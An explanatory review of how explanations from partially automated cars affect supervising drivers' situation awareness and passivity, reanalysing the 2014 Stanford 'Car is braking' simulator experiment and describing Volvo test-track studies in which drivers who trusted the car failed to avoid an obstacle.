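# Explaining a Car's Automated Actions to the Driver Who Supervises It: Situation Awareness and Passivity

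## What a supervising driver has to know and do

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads, but the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for the driving. Instead of working the wheel and pedals, the driver has to watch the road and the car, and step in without being asked when the car gets something wrong. Engineers call this supervision, and psychologists were studying it in chemical plants and cockpits decades before these cars went on sale. To make supervision easier, carmakers and researchers have tried giving drivers explanations, which are messages or displays about what the car is doing or about to do, what it has detected, or why it acts. It is not obvious that these help, because a driver who knows more about the car's actions may supervise it better or may decide that it needs less supervision.

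A driver is supervising such a car at 110 km/h on a dry motorway when it starts to brake hard. The lane ahead looks empty, and a lorry is about forty metres behind. The car's sensors may have detected a lost tyre that the driver overlooked, in which case the driver should let the car brake. Or its software may have mistaken the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, in which case the driver should press the accelerator before the lorry arrives. The car travels about 30 metres in the first second, so the driver has time for one decision and hardly any for a second.

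To decide well, the driver has to have seen the road, including the lorry, and know what the car has detected. The driver then has to predict whether the car will brake to a stop or release the brakes, judge whether that suits the actual road, and move a foot in time. An explanation can help with some of this. From "Obstacle ahead" on the dashboard, the driver learns what the car has detected, but nothing about the lorry, and the car could display the same message if it mistook a shadow for a tyre.

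### Who has to notice the failure

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the car could drive anywhere in any condition. Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, and the driver must supervise throughout. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis on vibrating cues for drivers, gives Tesla's Autopilot as an example. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives without supervision under set conditions. The driver may read or play a game, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, which can be a sound, a displayed message, a vibration or a combination of these.

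A Level 2 driver has to notice when something is wrong, because the car may make a mistake without any warning (a silent failure), and then only the driver can catch it. A Level 3 driver may not be looking when the car brakes for the shadow, and the design relies on the car to prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits.

Explanations therefore serve different purposes at the two levels. They mostly help a Level 3 driver who has not been watching the road to understand the current situation again. A Level 2 driver needs them to help expose errors that the car has not detected, which seems much harder to achieve when the same car generates the explanations. Many experiments on explanations simulate Level 3 or higher, so their results cannot be assumed to apply to supervision. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, also point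 out that a vehicle with several modes can switch between supervised and unsupervised driving within one trip, so the driver first has to know which of the two applies.

### Situation awareness, and how researchers measure it

Most of this research describes what the driver knows with a term from aviation, situation awareness. The usual definition comes from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. It has three levels, each of which depends on the one before. Level 1 is perceiving the things around you. Level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. (These numbers have nothing to do with the levels of automation, although both often turn up in the same paragraph.)

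On the motorway, a driver at level 1 has seen the empty lane, the bridge's shadow and the lorry, and has felt the brakes. At level 2, the driver understands that the car is treating the shadow as an obstacle. At level 3, the driver foresees that the car will keep slowing and that the lorry will close the gap. Even a driver with perfect eyesight and full attention can reach level 1 without reaching level 2, because the view through the windscreen doesn't show how the car's software has classified the shadow. Explanations could most plausibly help with level 2.

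Researchers measure situation awareness in two main ways. The first is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment participants cannot predict, hides the scene, and asks questions with right and wrong answers. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) wrote one question for each level of situation awareness. For a training scene with a pedestrian, they asked which road user was in front of the car, what had drawn the participant's attention, and what would need extra attention or intervention if the scene resumed. The correct answer to the last question was that the car might hit the pedestrian. Participants answered three questions in each of six scenes, so the maximum score was 18.

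SAGAT's great strength is that the experimenter checks participants' answers against the facts. But it samples only a few moments and tests only what people can recall from them, and participants who expect questions about pedestrians may start looking for pedestrians. It also requires freezing the scene, which researchers can do in a simulator or a video but not on a public road. When researchers use SAGAT to test explanations, there is a further problem. If a display has just indicated a pedestrian, a participant can answer the perception question from the display without having looked at the street, and the score rises just as it would if they had looked.

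The second method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people after the drive to rate their own awareness, including how well they understood the situation. It is cheap and doesn't interrupt the drive, so researchers can use it in real vehicles. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a study in which 22 volunteer test pilots answered questions during the flight and then filled in SART before the debriefing, as a check on their earlier answers. However, people can't lower their ratings for something they never noticed, such as a cyclist. They may also overrate their awareness after a drive in which nothing went wrong. If an explanation raises SART scores, drivers feel that they understand the situation better, but researchers need other evidence that they do.

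### Why watching makes people passive

Passivity here means letting the car detect problems or respond to them while the driver is still responsible for both. The older literature on automation suggests that much of this passivity comes from the job of supervising itself rather than from laziness.

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator chiefly to monitor the automatics and take over in abnormal conditions. Its central irony is that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on the human operator. Yet operators are badly placed to contribute. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Adding an automatic alarm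 leaves a similar problem, because somebody has to notice when the alarm is not working, and operators do not closely watch a system that has run acceptably for a long time.

Taking over is no easier than watching. Manual skills fade without use, and an operator in control also keeps an updated mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and past decisions, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervising driver on the motorway has only a second or two to do the same.

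Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. Designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. In one respect, driving is easier to supervise than the plants she described, because most adults can tell a shadow from a tyre without a computer, but the driver still cannot see what the car has taken the shadow for.

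Better technology does not obviously solve these problems. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable. Endsley (2018), in a set of slides titled *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, treats reliability as part of the problem. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. The same slides list how far carmakers' test vehicles in California drove in 2017 between disengagements, the moments at which the automated mode ended. The distance was 4.5 miles for Mercedes-Benz and 5,596 miles for Waymo. A driver who goes thousands of miles without an error has more chance to drift off, and more reason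 to think watching is pointless, than one who has to step in every few miles.

Endsley and Kiris tested the mechanism in a 1995 experiment. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that supplies or makes decisions, and the experimenters varied how much control the person kept. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Avetisyan and colleagues summarise the result as passive operators keeping the low-level information (level 1) but losing comprehension (level 2). Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively taking in the machine's conclusions. The experiment measured awareness and decision time in a task much slower than emergency braking. Even so, it suggests that keeping drivers' eyes on the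 road may not solve the problem, because the passive operators lost comprehension even though they had seen the relevant information.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, later named this role the "passive information processor", who follows the actions of another controller in order to accept or reject them. A driver reading explanations does nearly the same thing. They also recount how the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't know about the failure until the autopilot itself gave out and the jet fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by correcting for it.

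Manual control takes up attention too, so none of this is a case for doing everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear moving targets from a screen under ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. The students missed the most targets under fully manual control and cleared the most when the computer helped carry out actions and the person chose the strategy. In a lunar lander simulator study described in the aviation review, thirteen people's workload rose and their awareness fell with each additional control loop they had to close by hand. Automation frees some attention, and what matters is whether the person directs it to the situation or to something else.

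Researchers commonly used "out of the loop" loosely, sometimes for anyone not steering and sometimes only for people not paying attention. Merat and colleagues, an international working group from universities, carmakers and research institutes, proposed definitions that separate the two. A driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop monitors the situation but does not physically control the car. A driver out of the loop does not monitor the situation, even if they have both hands on the wheel.

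Level 2 automation thus requires the driver to stay on the loop. By the group's standard, the driver must monitor the state and actions of the automation as well as the traffic, and understand how the situation will develop. The group treated the three conditions as regions of a continuum. This fits the supervising driver well, because eyes forward and hands near the wheel don't show how closely the driver is following the drive. Much of the evidence for the consequences they list of being out of the loop (unnoticed changes of mode, complacency, failure to check mirrors and crossings) came from aviation or simulators, and they called for research into whether it holds on real roads.

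### Two opposed predictions

Whether an explanation brings a driver back onto the loop depends largely on how it affects the driver's mental model and trust. A mental model is a person's working idea of how the automation behaves and where it fails. The driver on the motorway who has learned that the car tends to brake under bridges will interpret the sudden braking correctly before any message appears. Merat and colleagues cite evidence that operators with well-developed models detect disturbances faster.

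Trust is the driver's confidence in the system. Endsley's slides show it ranging from under-trust, which leads people to resist the technology, to over-trust, which makes them complacent. Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches what the system can do in the current situation. A driver who is right to trust a car on motorways in general may still be wrong to trust it under a particular bridge. Endsley lists what an overseer would have to know to judge when to trust the system: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is inside the conditions its designers planned for, and whether its actions will achieve what the overseer wants. Few dashboards show whether the data is good or whether the car is inside those planned conditions.

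One prediction is that explanations supply this missing knowledge. The driver would learn what the car has detected and what it will do next, correct their mental model over many such messages, and trust the car only when it is reliable, overriding it otherwise. Bainbridge offers some support for this. She argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise someone who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where the disagreement began.

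The opposite prediction is that explanations make drivers more passive. A steady run of sensible messages may reassure drivers that the car is handling the situation. A display may draw their eyes from the road, and considering a message takes time they could have used to brake. Bainbridge's paper also has some evidence for this. When plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Bainbridge adds that operators will not watch a screen of target values if the control system rarely fails. She also cites a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

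A driving study gives the reassurance argument some indirect support. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) reports that participants had higher situation awareness and checked the surrounding traffic more often when the automation failed than in error-free drives. Their awareness was also higher after exposure to material about risk. People seem to watch more closely when they have reason to doubt the car, so a message that reassures them could make them less watchful. This is an inference, because the study varied risk and reliability rather than explanations, and it concerned Level 3 automation.

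The predictions are compatible, since a driver may learn something true about the car from a message and also stop checking because of it. The message's content probably matters a good deal. A 2014 Stanford simulator experiment compared a how message, "Car is braking", with a why message, "Obstacle ahead". The two leave a driver with quite different things to check.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

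Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from studies that measured different things. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from Endsley's time as chief scientist, lists lowered situation awareness, increased workload and poorly calibrated trust as separate problems of automation. It adds that decision aids often slow decisions and improve their accuracy less than designers hoped. For a supervising driver, intervention is another thing to measure separately.

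| Outcome | Usual measures | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Questions during a freeze; self-rating after the drive | Whether the driver would act on the knowledge, and in time |
| Trust | Questionnaires; how much the driver looks away from the road | Whether the trust fits what the car can do |
| Workload | Questionnaires on attention, time pressure and stress | Whether a low load means an easy task or an idle driver |
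| Intervention | Failures caught, reaction time, collisions, needless overrides | Whether the driver understood the failure or only reacted to an alarm |

Trust is the easiest outcome to misread. Avetisyan and colleagues used a standard six-item scale, with an item on whether the car performed well enough for the participant to engage in other activities. That is a fair question for the Level 3 and 4 cars in their study, but a Level 2 driver who agreed would be reporting passivity, and the answer would be scored as a success.

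Trust can also rise without awareness. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who had another task to do received full information about obstacles on the road, limited information, or none. Both kinds of information raised trust, but only full information raised self-rated awareness, mainly because drivers felt they understood the situation better. The effect of limited information is what the pessimistic prediction would lead one to expect.

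Pandey's thesis has the clearest case of both predictions coming true at once. Participants played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulator of a Level 4 car, which needs no supervision on its route, while some of them received vibrations that stood for particular road and traffic conditions. Those who got the vibrations answered more of the awareness questions correctly but looked up at the road fewer times. That is a good result at Level 4, since the driver was free to play and ended up better informed. A Level 2 driver who responded the same way would know more about what the car had detected but would be less likely to see what it had missed.

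## "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead": the Stanford simulator experiment of 2014

The how and why messages mentioned above come from a driving-simulator experiment at Stanford University, supported by Nissan. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) asked what a car should announce when it is about to brake by itself. (The paper appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2015, so later works give it either date.) They concluded that drivers who hear only "Car is braking" become passive, while drivers who also hear the reason drive more safely. If that is right, the wording of a message can determine whether the optimistic or pessimistic prediction about explanations comes true.

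The experiment grew out of a 1990 argument by Donald Norman, a design researcher, that the problem with automation was poor feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. Feedback tells an operator the result of something the system has already done. Koo and colleagues thought this came too late for a driver in traffic and proposed feedforward, a message that arrives before the car acts. They reasoned that with some notice, the driver could respond properly and would see that the car had a good reason for taking control.

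Koo and colleagues classed the feedforward message "Car is braking" as internal information, about the car's activity, and "Obstacle ahead" as external information, about the situation. They expected drivers to prefer hearing both and to drive better as a result, because people are usually more comfortable working with a machine when they know why it acts as it does.

### What the students drove and heard

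The participants were 64 Stanford students, half of them women, aged 18 to 27 and with an average of about five years' driving experience. They sat in a cut-down Ford Mustang with working pedals and a force-feedback steering wheel, facing three screens that filled 160 degrees of their view. After five minutes of practice they drove a 12-kilometre course through city, suburbs and highway, with speed limits from 30 to 65 miles per hour. The researchers asked them to drive safely and obey the traffic rules.

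The students did almost all of the driving themselves. The car braked for them only when a collision was imminent, for instance when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared in the road. The researchers explained beforehand that this function was purely for safety and that the voice alerts signalled the car's own action. The simulator could not reproduce the feeling of slowing down, so the researchers used a braking sound and a force on the brake pedal instead.

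Koo and colleagues divided the students into four groups of sixteen, according to whether the car gave a how message, a why message, both or neither. When the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", another "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the last heard nothing. The voice had a standard American accent and a neutral tone. Each student experienced only one version, so when Koo and colleagues write that drivers preferred a message, they mean that one group gave better ratings than another.

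The alert and the braking were about one second apart. The description of the timing is ambiguous, but Koo and colleagues call the messages advance explanations throughout, so the voice presumably came first. This gave little warning, since a car at the course's top speed covers 29 metres in one second. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes more than two seconds to say at a normal pace, so the brakes would have come on before the voice reached the word "obstacle". Students in that group therefore got the car's action as feedforward and the reason as something closer to feedback. The experiment also can't show that feedforward works better than feedback, because all three messages came at the same point. Later experiments varied the timing.

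The simulator recorded six measures of driving: collisions, speeding incidents, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, road-edge excursions (times the car strayed over the edge of the road) and total driving time. Afterwards the students rated adjectives on a ten-point scale. Koo and colleagues combined the ratings for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" into an index of how the students had felt, which they call emotional valence, and those for "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" into an index of how well the students accepted the car.

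These measures cover only some of the four outcomes in the table above. The acceptance index comes closest to measuring trust. The experiment did not test situation awareness, ask the students to rate their own, or measure workload. The driving measures show how safely the students drove, but not whether they would have caught a mistake by the car.

### One driving measure out of six

Only road-edge excursions differed between the groups. Students who heard only "Car is braking" left the road 2.81 times on average, while those who also heard the reason left it 1.06 times. Each group had sixteen students, so the totals were 45 and 17 excursions.

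To judge the size of such a gap, researchers divide it by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The published standard deviations, which measure that spread, are 1.68 for the how group and 0.92 for the combined group:

(2.81 − 1.06) / √((1.68² + 0.92²) / 2) = 1.75 / 1.35 ≈ 1.3

Anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered a large difference, but groups of sixteen give an imprecise estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to about 2.

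Koo and colleagues tested for an interaction, which means that the effect of one message depends on whether the other is present. They report F(1,60) = 6.92 and p < 0.01, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no interaction. That F value gives a p of about 0.011. The error would hardly matter if excursions had been the only measure, but there were six. Even if the messages had no effect, six independent measures would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p below 0.05. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of measures, which would require a p of about 0.008 here, so the result for excursions narrowly misses the threshold.

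The effect may still well be real. Koo and colleagues had predicted that the combined message would improve driving, although they report no prediction about excursions specifically, and a direct comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.001. But these are the worst and best of four groups, and choosing the extremes to compare tends to exaggerate the gap. The finding seems promising but needs to be replicated.

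Hearing only the why message, "Obstacle ahead", made no difference to excursions compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues write in the abstract that why information "led to better driving performance", but this holds only in comparison with the how message alone. In the conclusion, they write more carefully that why information "maintains good driving performance". This experiment gives a carmaker whose cars brake silently no reason to expect safer driving after adding "Obstacle ahead", and some reason to expect worse driving after adding "Car is braking".

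The other five driving measures showed no significant effect. This is unsurprising for collisions, since the car braked by itself in every group whenever one was imminent. A difference could have appeared in missed stop signs, missed red lights and speeding, which depended entirely on the student.

### What the students liked and accepted

Students who heard a reason accepted the car more. The acceptance index averaged 24.32 for the two groups that heard "obstacle ahead" in some form and 21.35 for the two that did not. Koo and colleagues describe the index as an average of ten-point ratings, but both figures exceed 10, so they must be sums of the ratings for the four adjectives. The average rating per adjective was about 6.1 with a reason and 5.3 without, a moderate difference.

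Koo and colleagues treat this index as a measure of trust. It includes "reliable", which fits, but also "dominant", which a driver might well say of a car they did not trust. More importantly, all the students drove a car that braked for real obstacles, so higher acceptance of it could be well calibrated. The experiment did not include an unreliable car, so it could not show whether acceptance would fall when it should.

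The emotional results are harder to interpret because the reported scores contradict the conclusion. Koo and colleagues write that students felt worst with the combined message, and they give that group an average of 15.57. They write that feelings were most positive without the how message and give an average of 11.75, apparently for the group that heard only "Obstacle ahead". But they also say they reversed the scores so that a higher number means a better mood. By that rule, the students who heard the combined message were happier.

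The printed averages are probably the unreversed ones, adding up anxiety, annoyance and frustration, though this can't be confirmed from the published numbers. The negative words would then have averaged about 5.2 out of 10 with the combined message and 3.9 with the reason alone, which fits the rest of Koo and colleagues' argument. The p value is also wrong, and by more than the one for excursions. F(1,60) = 5.90 gives a p of about 0.018, not the p < 0.001 printed in the paper. If both averages come from groups of sixteen, comparing them directly gives a p of about 0.08, so the evidence that the combined message bothered people is fairly weak.

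| Measure | Published averages | Effect tested | p as printed | p from the F value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-edge excursions | 2.81 how only; 1.06 how and why | Interaction | < 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.3 |
| Emotional valence | 15.57 how and why; 11.75 without how | Interaction | < 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Machine acceptance | 24.32 with a reason; 21.35 without | Why message | < 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

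Koo and colleagues attribute drivers' dislike of the combined message to overload, because a driver who hears about the car and the road at once has no time to decide which to think about first. This is plausible, since the message lasts two seconds and starts one second before the car brakes. They conclude that the messages drivers like may not be the ones that make them drive safely, and recommend the combined message for critical situations and the reason alone for others. That advice depends on the car identifying critical situations correctly. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it will classify the situation as critical and give the driver its most persuasive message.

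### Whether "Car is braking" made anyone passive

The paper's most influential idea is its explanation of the 45 excursions. Koo and colleagues use the psychological term locus of control, meaning whether people feel that events depend on themselves or on something outside them. In their account, "Car is braking" leads drivers to think that the car is in charge and will react for them. Such passivity would have been harmless if limited to braking, but the car could do nothing else, so the passivity must have spread to steering. Koo and colleagues find this spread notable.

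This mechanism would be important if confirmed, because a true message would be making the driver worse at a task the message does not mention. But the experiment did not measure passivity. Koo and colleagues inferred it from the same excursions they used it to explain. The students answered no question about who was responsible for the car, and the six driving measures did not include reaction time or whether the students reached for the brake.

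The results don't fit the account particularly well either. The students who drove best also heard "Car is braking", followed by the reason. If hearing those words leads drivers to leave responsibility to the car, the next four words must reverse that effect. Koo and colleagues do suggest that the combined message helps drivers keep responsibility, but they give no independent evidence for it. Drivers passive enough to neglect the steering might also be expected to miss more stop signs or run more red lights, but the how group did not measurably do so. With sixteen students per group, a modest effect on those measures could have gone undetected.

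An excursion is also an ambiguous sign of passivity. A student may drift off the road because their attention has wandered, or swerve off it because they overreact to a jaywalker. Koo and colleagues describe the how group as drifting out of their lane, but do not report whether the excursions happened around the braking events or on quiet stretches between them. That breakdown would have helped a good deal to tell passive drivers from startled ones.

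Koo and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on situation awareness, for why the how message harms driving. A driver who hears that the car is braking, but not why, is left wondering what is wrong. In Endsley's terms, the driver has perceived the braking (level 1) without comprehending it (level 2), and so cannot respond well.

However, students who heard nothing also felt the car brake without hearing a reason, yet "Obstacle ahead" did not improve on silence. The most likely explanation is that the students could see the debris or the jaywalker through the windscreen and didn't need a voice to point it out. But the how group could see the same obstacles, so if the view was enough for the silent group to understand the braking, it should have been enough for the how group too.

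An explanation based on attention fits the results of the four groups somewhat better. "Car is braking" may draw a driver's attention to the car when it should be on the road, and adding "due to obstacle ahead" may direct it back to the road. Neither silence nor "Obstacle ahead" draws attention away from the road. This is also speculation, but it shows that passivity is not the only possible explanation for the results. Simple additions to the experiment could have helped distinguish between the explanations. Freezing the simulation after an alert and asking what the car was braking for would have tested awareness, eye tracking would have tested attention, and asking drivers who was in charge would have tested the locus of control.

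Koo and colleagues suggest other reasons why people might dislike the how message. It may be redundant, since drivers notice braking anyway. It may also seem impolite, because people tend to respond to machines as they do to other people, and it is inconsiderate to announce something without helping the listener deal with it. These reasons could explain the dislike, but they don't explain why anyone would leave the road.

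### How far the task was from supervision

The students steered, accelerated and did most of the braking themselves, and the car braked automatically only in an emergency. Koo and colleagues call this semi-autonomous driving, but the students were not supervising a car that drove itself. The Society of Automotive Engineers classifies this kind of emergency braking as Level 0, because it acts only for a moment and does not take over the ongoing driving. By the definitions of Merat and colleagues, students who were watching the road while they steered were in the loop, whereas a Level 2 driver is on the loop at best.

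The paper describes no occasion on which the car braked for nothing or failed to brake for something, so the students had no errors to catch. A driver who let the car do all the emergency braking was doing the right thing. The experiment therefore did not measure intervention in the sense used here, which is the outcome that matters most for supervision. It cannot show whether "Obstacle ahead" would make someone more or less willing to press the accelerator when the car brakes for a shadow.

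Even the excursion result would look different at Level 2. A student in the Mustang who stopped steering properly would run over the road edge within seconds and notice. A car that keeps its own lane can stay centred for many minutes while the driver pays no attention, so excursions would reveal nothing about the driver until the system failed. Passivity could be more common at Level 2 and much harder to detect.

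It is hard to say whether the how message would then do more harm or less. A driver whose hands are idle may be less sure who is responsible, so a phrase that seems to assign responsibility to the car might do more harm. Or the phrase might add very little, because the driver has already watched the car handle everything for half an hour. The students also heard their messages during a single short session. Car owners would hear them for years and might stop listening, or might learn from them where the car tends to brake. Koo and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a simulator differs from real traffic and that older or newer drivers might react differently.

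### What follow-up work has supported

No published experiment appears to have repeated the original design, with manual steering, automatic braking and the same four groups. The nearest work is Koo's 2014 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, which covers four experiments. Two used voice alerts in a simulator, and two used a visual display in a real car on public roads, with more of the driving automated. Across the four, advance alerts reduced anxiety and increased drivers' alertness, trust and sense of control. Drivers also found the reason for an action more salient than its announcement. The increased sense of control is slightly at odds with the locus-of-control account, though it concerns advance alerts in general and not the how message alone.

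Koo, Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations*, returned to automatic braking in a simulator to test a voice alert that announced it. The alerts strongly affected how drivers experienced the drive and responded to the car. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) reports that the study had 40 participants and that appropriate voice alerts relieved anxiety. This supports the idea that people prefer some notice before a car brakes by itself. However, it concerns feelings about an alert and adds no evidence about the difference between explaining how and why a car acts. The 2014 experiment remains the only evidence for the excursion result.

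Later papers have often cited that experiment for more than it measured. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), a study of when a car should talk to its passengers, cites it as showing that why explanations improve understanding and trust compared with descriptions of the action. The 2014 paper has "understanding" in its title, but no question in the experiment tested it. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* describes the improvement in driving performance as "felt by drivers", although the simulator recorded it. The terms "how" and "why" have also been adopted more widely than the comparison between them. Avgousti's master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (2025), sorts a car's messages into how and why, but then compares spoken with written versions, using 36 people in a simulated driverless car.

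Researchers have adapted the comparison to Level 3, where the driver has to take over on request, and the results only partly match Stanford's. *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness* (2024) showed twenty people in a simulator four versions of a takeover request: a bare request, the reason for the car's failure, its outcome, or both. They then had to turn the way the navigation display indicated, and succeeded in 20 per cent of cases with the bare request, 35 per cent with the reason, 70 per cent with the outcome and 90 per cent with both. All three explanations raised self-rated awareness. The combination did best, as at Stanford, but the reason alone was the least effective explanation, perhaps because a driver who has to act at once has little use for the cause of a sensor failure.

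*Towards Trustworthy Automation* (Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a pilot study with ten people, supports giving drivers information about the road. Participants watched videos while a simulated car drove, then had five seconds' warning before taking over. Some displays showed the hazard on the road, and others showed the car's confidence as a smiling, neutral or frowning face. A detailed picture of the hazard ranked first of five displays for awareness, trust and driving after the handover. The same picture with the face added ranked third. This resembles Stanford's preference for external over internal information, although a car's confidence is not the same as its action, and here the fuller display was not the safest.

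*Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024) also found a conflict between what drivers like and how they perform, but in the opposite direction. It tested 39 people who alternated between automated and manual driving. During the manual stretches, a voice warned them of what was ahead ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), of what would follow ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), or of both. Drivers preferred the fuller message but tended to respond to hazards more slowly with it. At Stanford, the fullest message seems to have been the least liked, and it went with the fewest road excursions. Wang's warnings came eight seconds before the event, which may explain why drivers didn't mind the extra words. The two experiments also used different measures, response speed in Wang's and road excursions at Stanford, and a driver can react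 late and still stay on the road.

The idea that explanations make drivers passive has remained mostly a concern among experts. Seven specialists whom Wang interviewed named overtrust and overreliance among the main risks of adding explanations, and spoke of "cognitive laziness". The closest behavioural evidence comes from *When more is less* (2025), a Level 3 simulator study with 48 people that varied how much a voice agent told the driver and how reliable it was. The amount of information affected takeover time and lane keeping. Drivers also took longer to take over with the reliable agent than with the unreliable one. This looks like the reassurance that the pessimistic prediction describes, but it came from the agent's reliability, not the wording of its messages, and the drivers did not have to watch the road beforehand. To observe passivity in supervision itself, researchers had to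 put people in a car that steered itself, tell them they were responsible for it, and let it fail without warning, as one group later did on a test track.

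## Drivers who were told to supervise and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), a team of safety researchers at Volvo Cars, describe three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. They supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then came up to an obstacle. In two of the experiments the car did nothing about the obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit it. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise and had explained the car's limits. The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle when they hit it, so they failed to intervene even though they were watching the road.

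### Half an hour without a mistake

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg, behind a robot-controlled lead car travelling at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver. After 30 minutes, the lead car suddenly swerved around either a full garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car in the lane.

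In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the videos of the same 76 drives and timed more closely when the object was visible. It first came into view over a crest, about 11 seconds before the XC90 reached it. The lead car then hid it for several seconds, and it was fully visible again with about 2.5 seconds left. The driver only had to steer around it or brake.

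The experiments differed mainly in how much the researchers explained beforehand and how they kept drivers attentive.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | A few sentences: the car drives itself, but please supervise it | Two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits | Half-hour class with videos, including obstacles the car does not detect |
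| Reminders | None | Messages after long glances away, then gentle slowing | Messages and sounds; half the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel |
| The car's response to the object | Braked to a stop | None | None |
| Drivers who hit it | None | 5 | 16 |

In the first experiment, more than a third of the drivers looked away from the road or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car braked. The reminders largely prevented such lapses. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for as long as eight seconds, and shortly before the obstacle appeared, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment.

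Of the drivers given the manual, 31 per cent crashed, compared with 27 per cent of those given the class, so the more detailed instruction made no measurable difference. But the second experiment had only 16 drivers, so the class could have prevented a good many crashes undetected. It is also unknown how many drivers would have crashed without instruction, because the car in the first experiment stopped by itself and no group drove the non-braking car uninstructed.

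Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it.

### What separated the drivers who crashed

According to a further analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 per cent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. Asked why they had trusted the car so much, some drivers said it had kept its lane and its distance without an error during the drive. A few in the second experiment reasoned, more sensibly, that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous. That reasoning wouldn't apply on a motorway,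 so the crash rate may overstate what would happen there.

Drivers also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who crashed gave an average of 6.2, and the others 3.8. When Pipkorn and colleagues split the drivers by this rating, they found that all 21 crashes were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none were among the 26 who reported low trust. However, the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and may have judged how much they had trusted the car by whether they had hit the garbage bag or swerved.

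The timing of the drivers' reactions is better evidence, because it comes from video and not from memory. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same moment, about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers typically started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres. The high-trust drivers seem to have noticed the problem as early as the low-trust drivers but waited longer for the car to deal with it. About half of those who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked.

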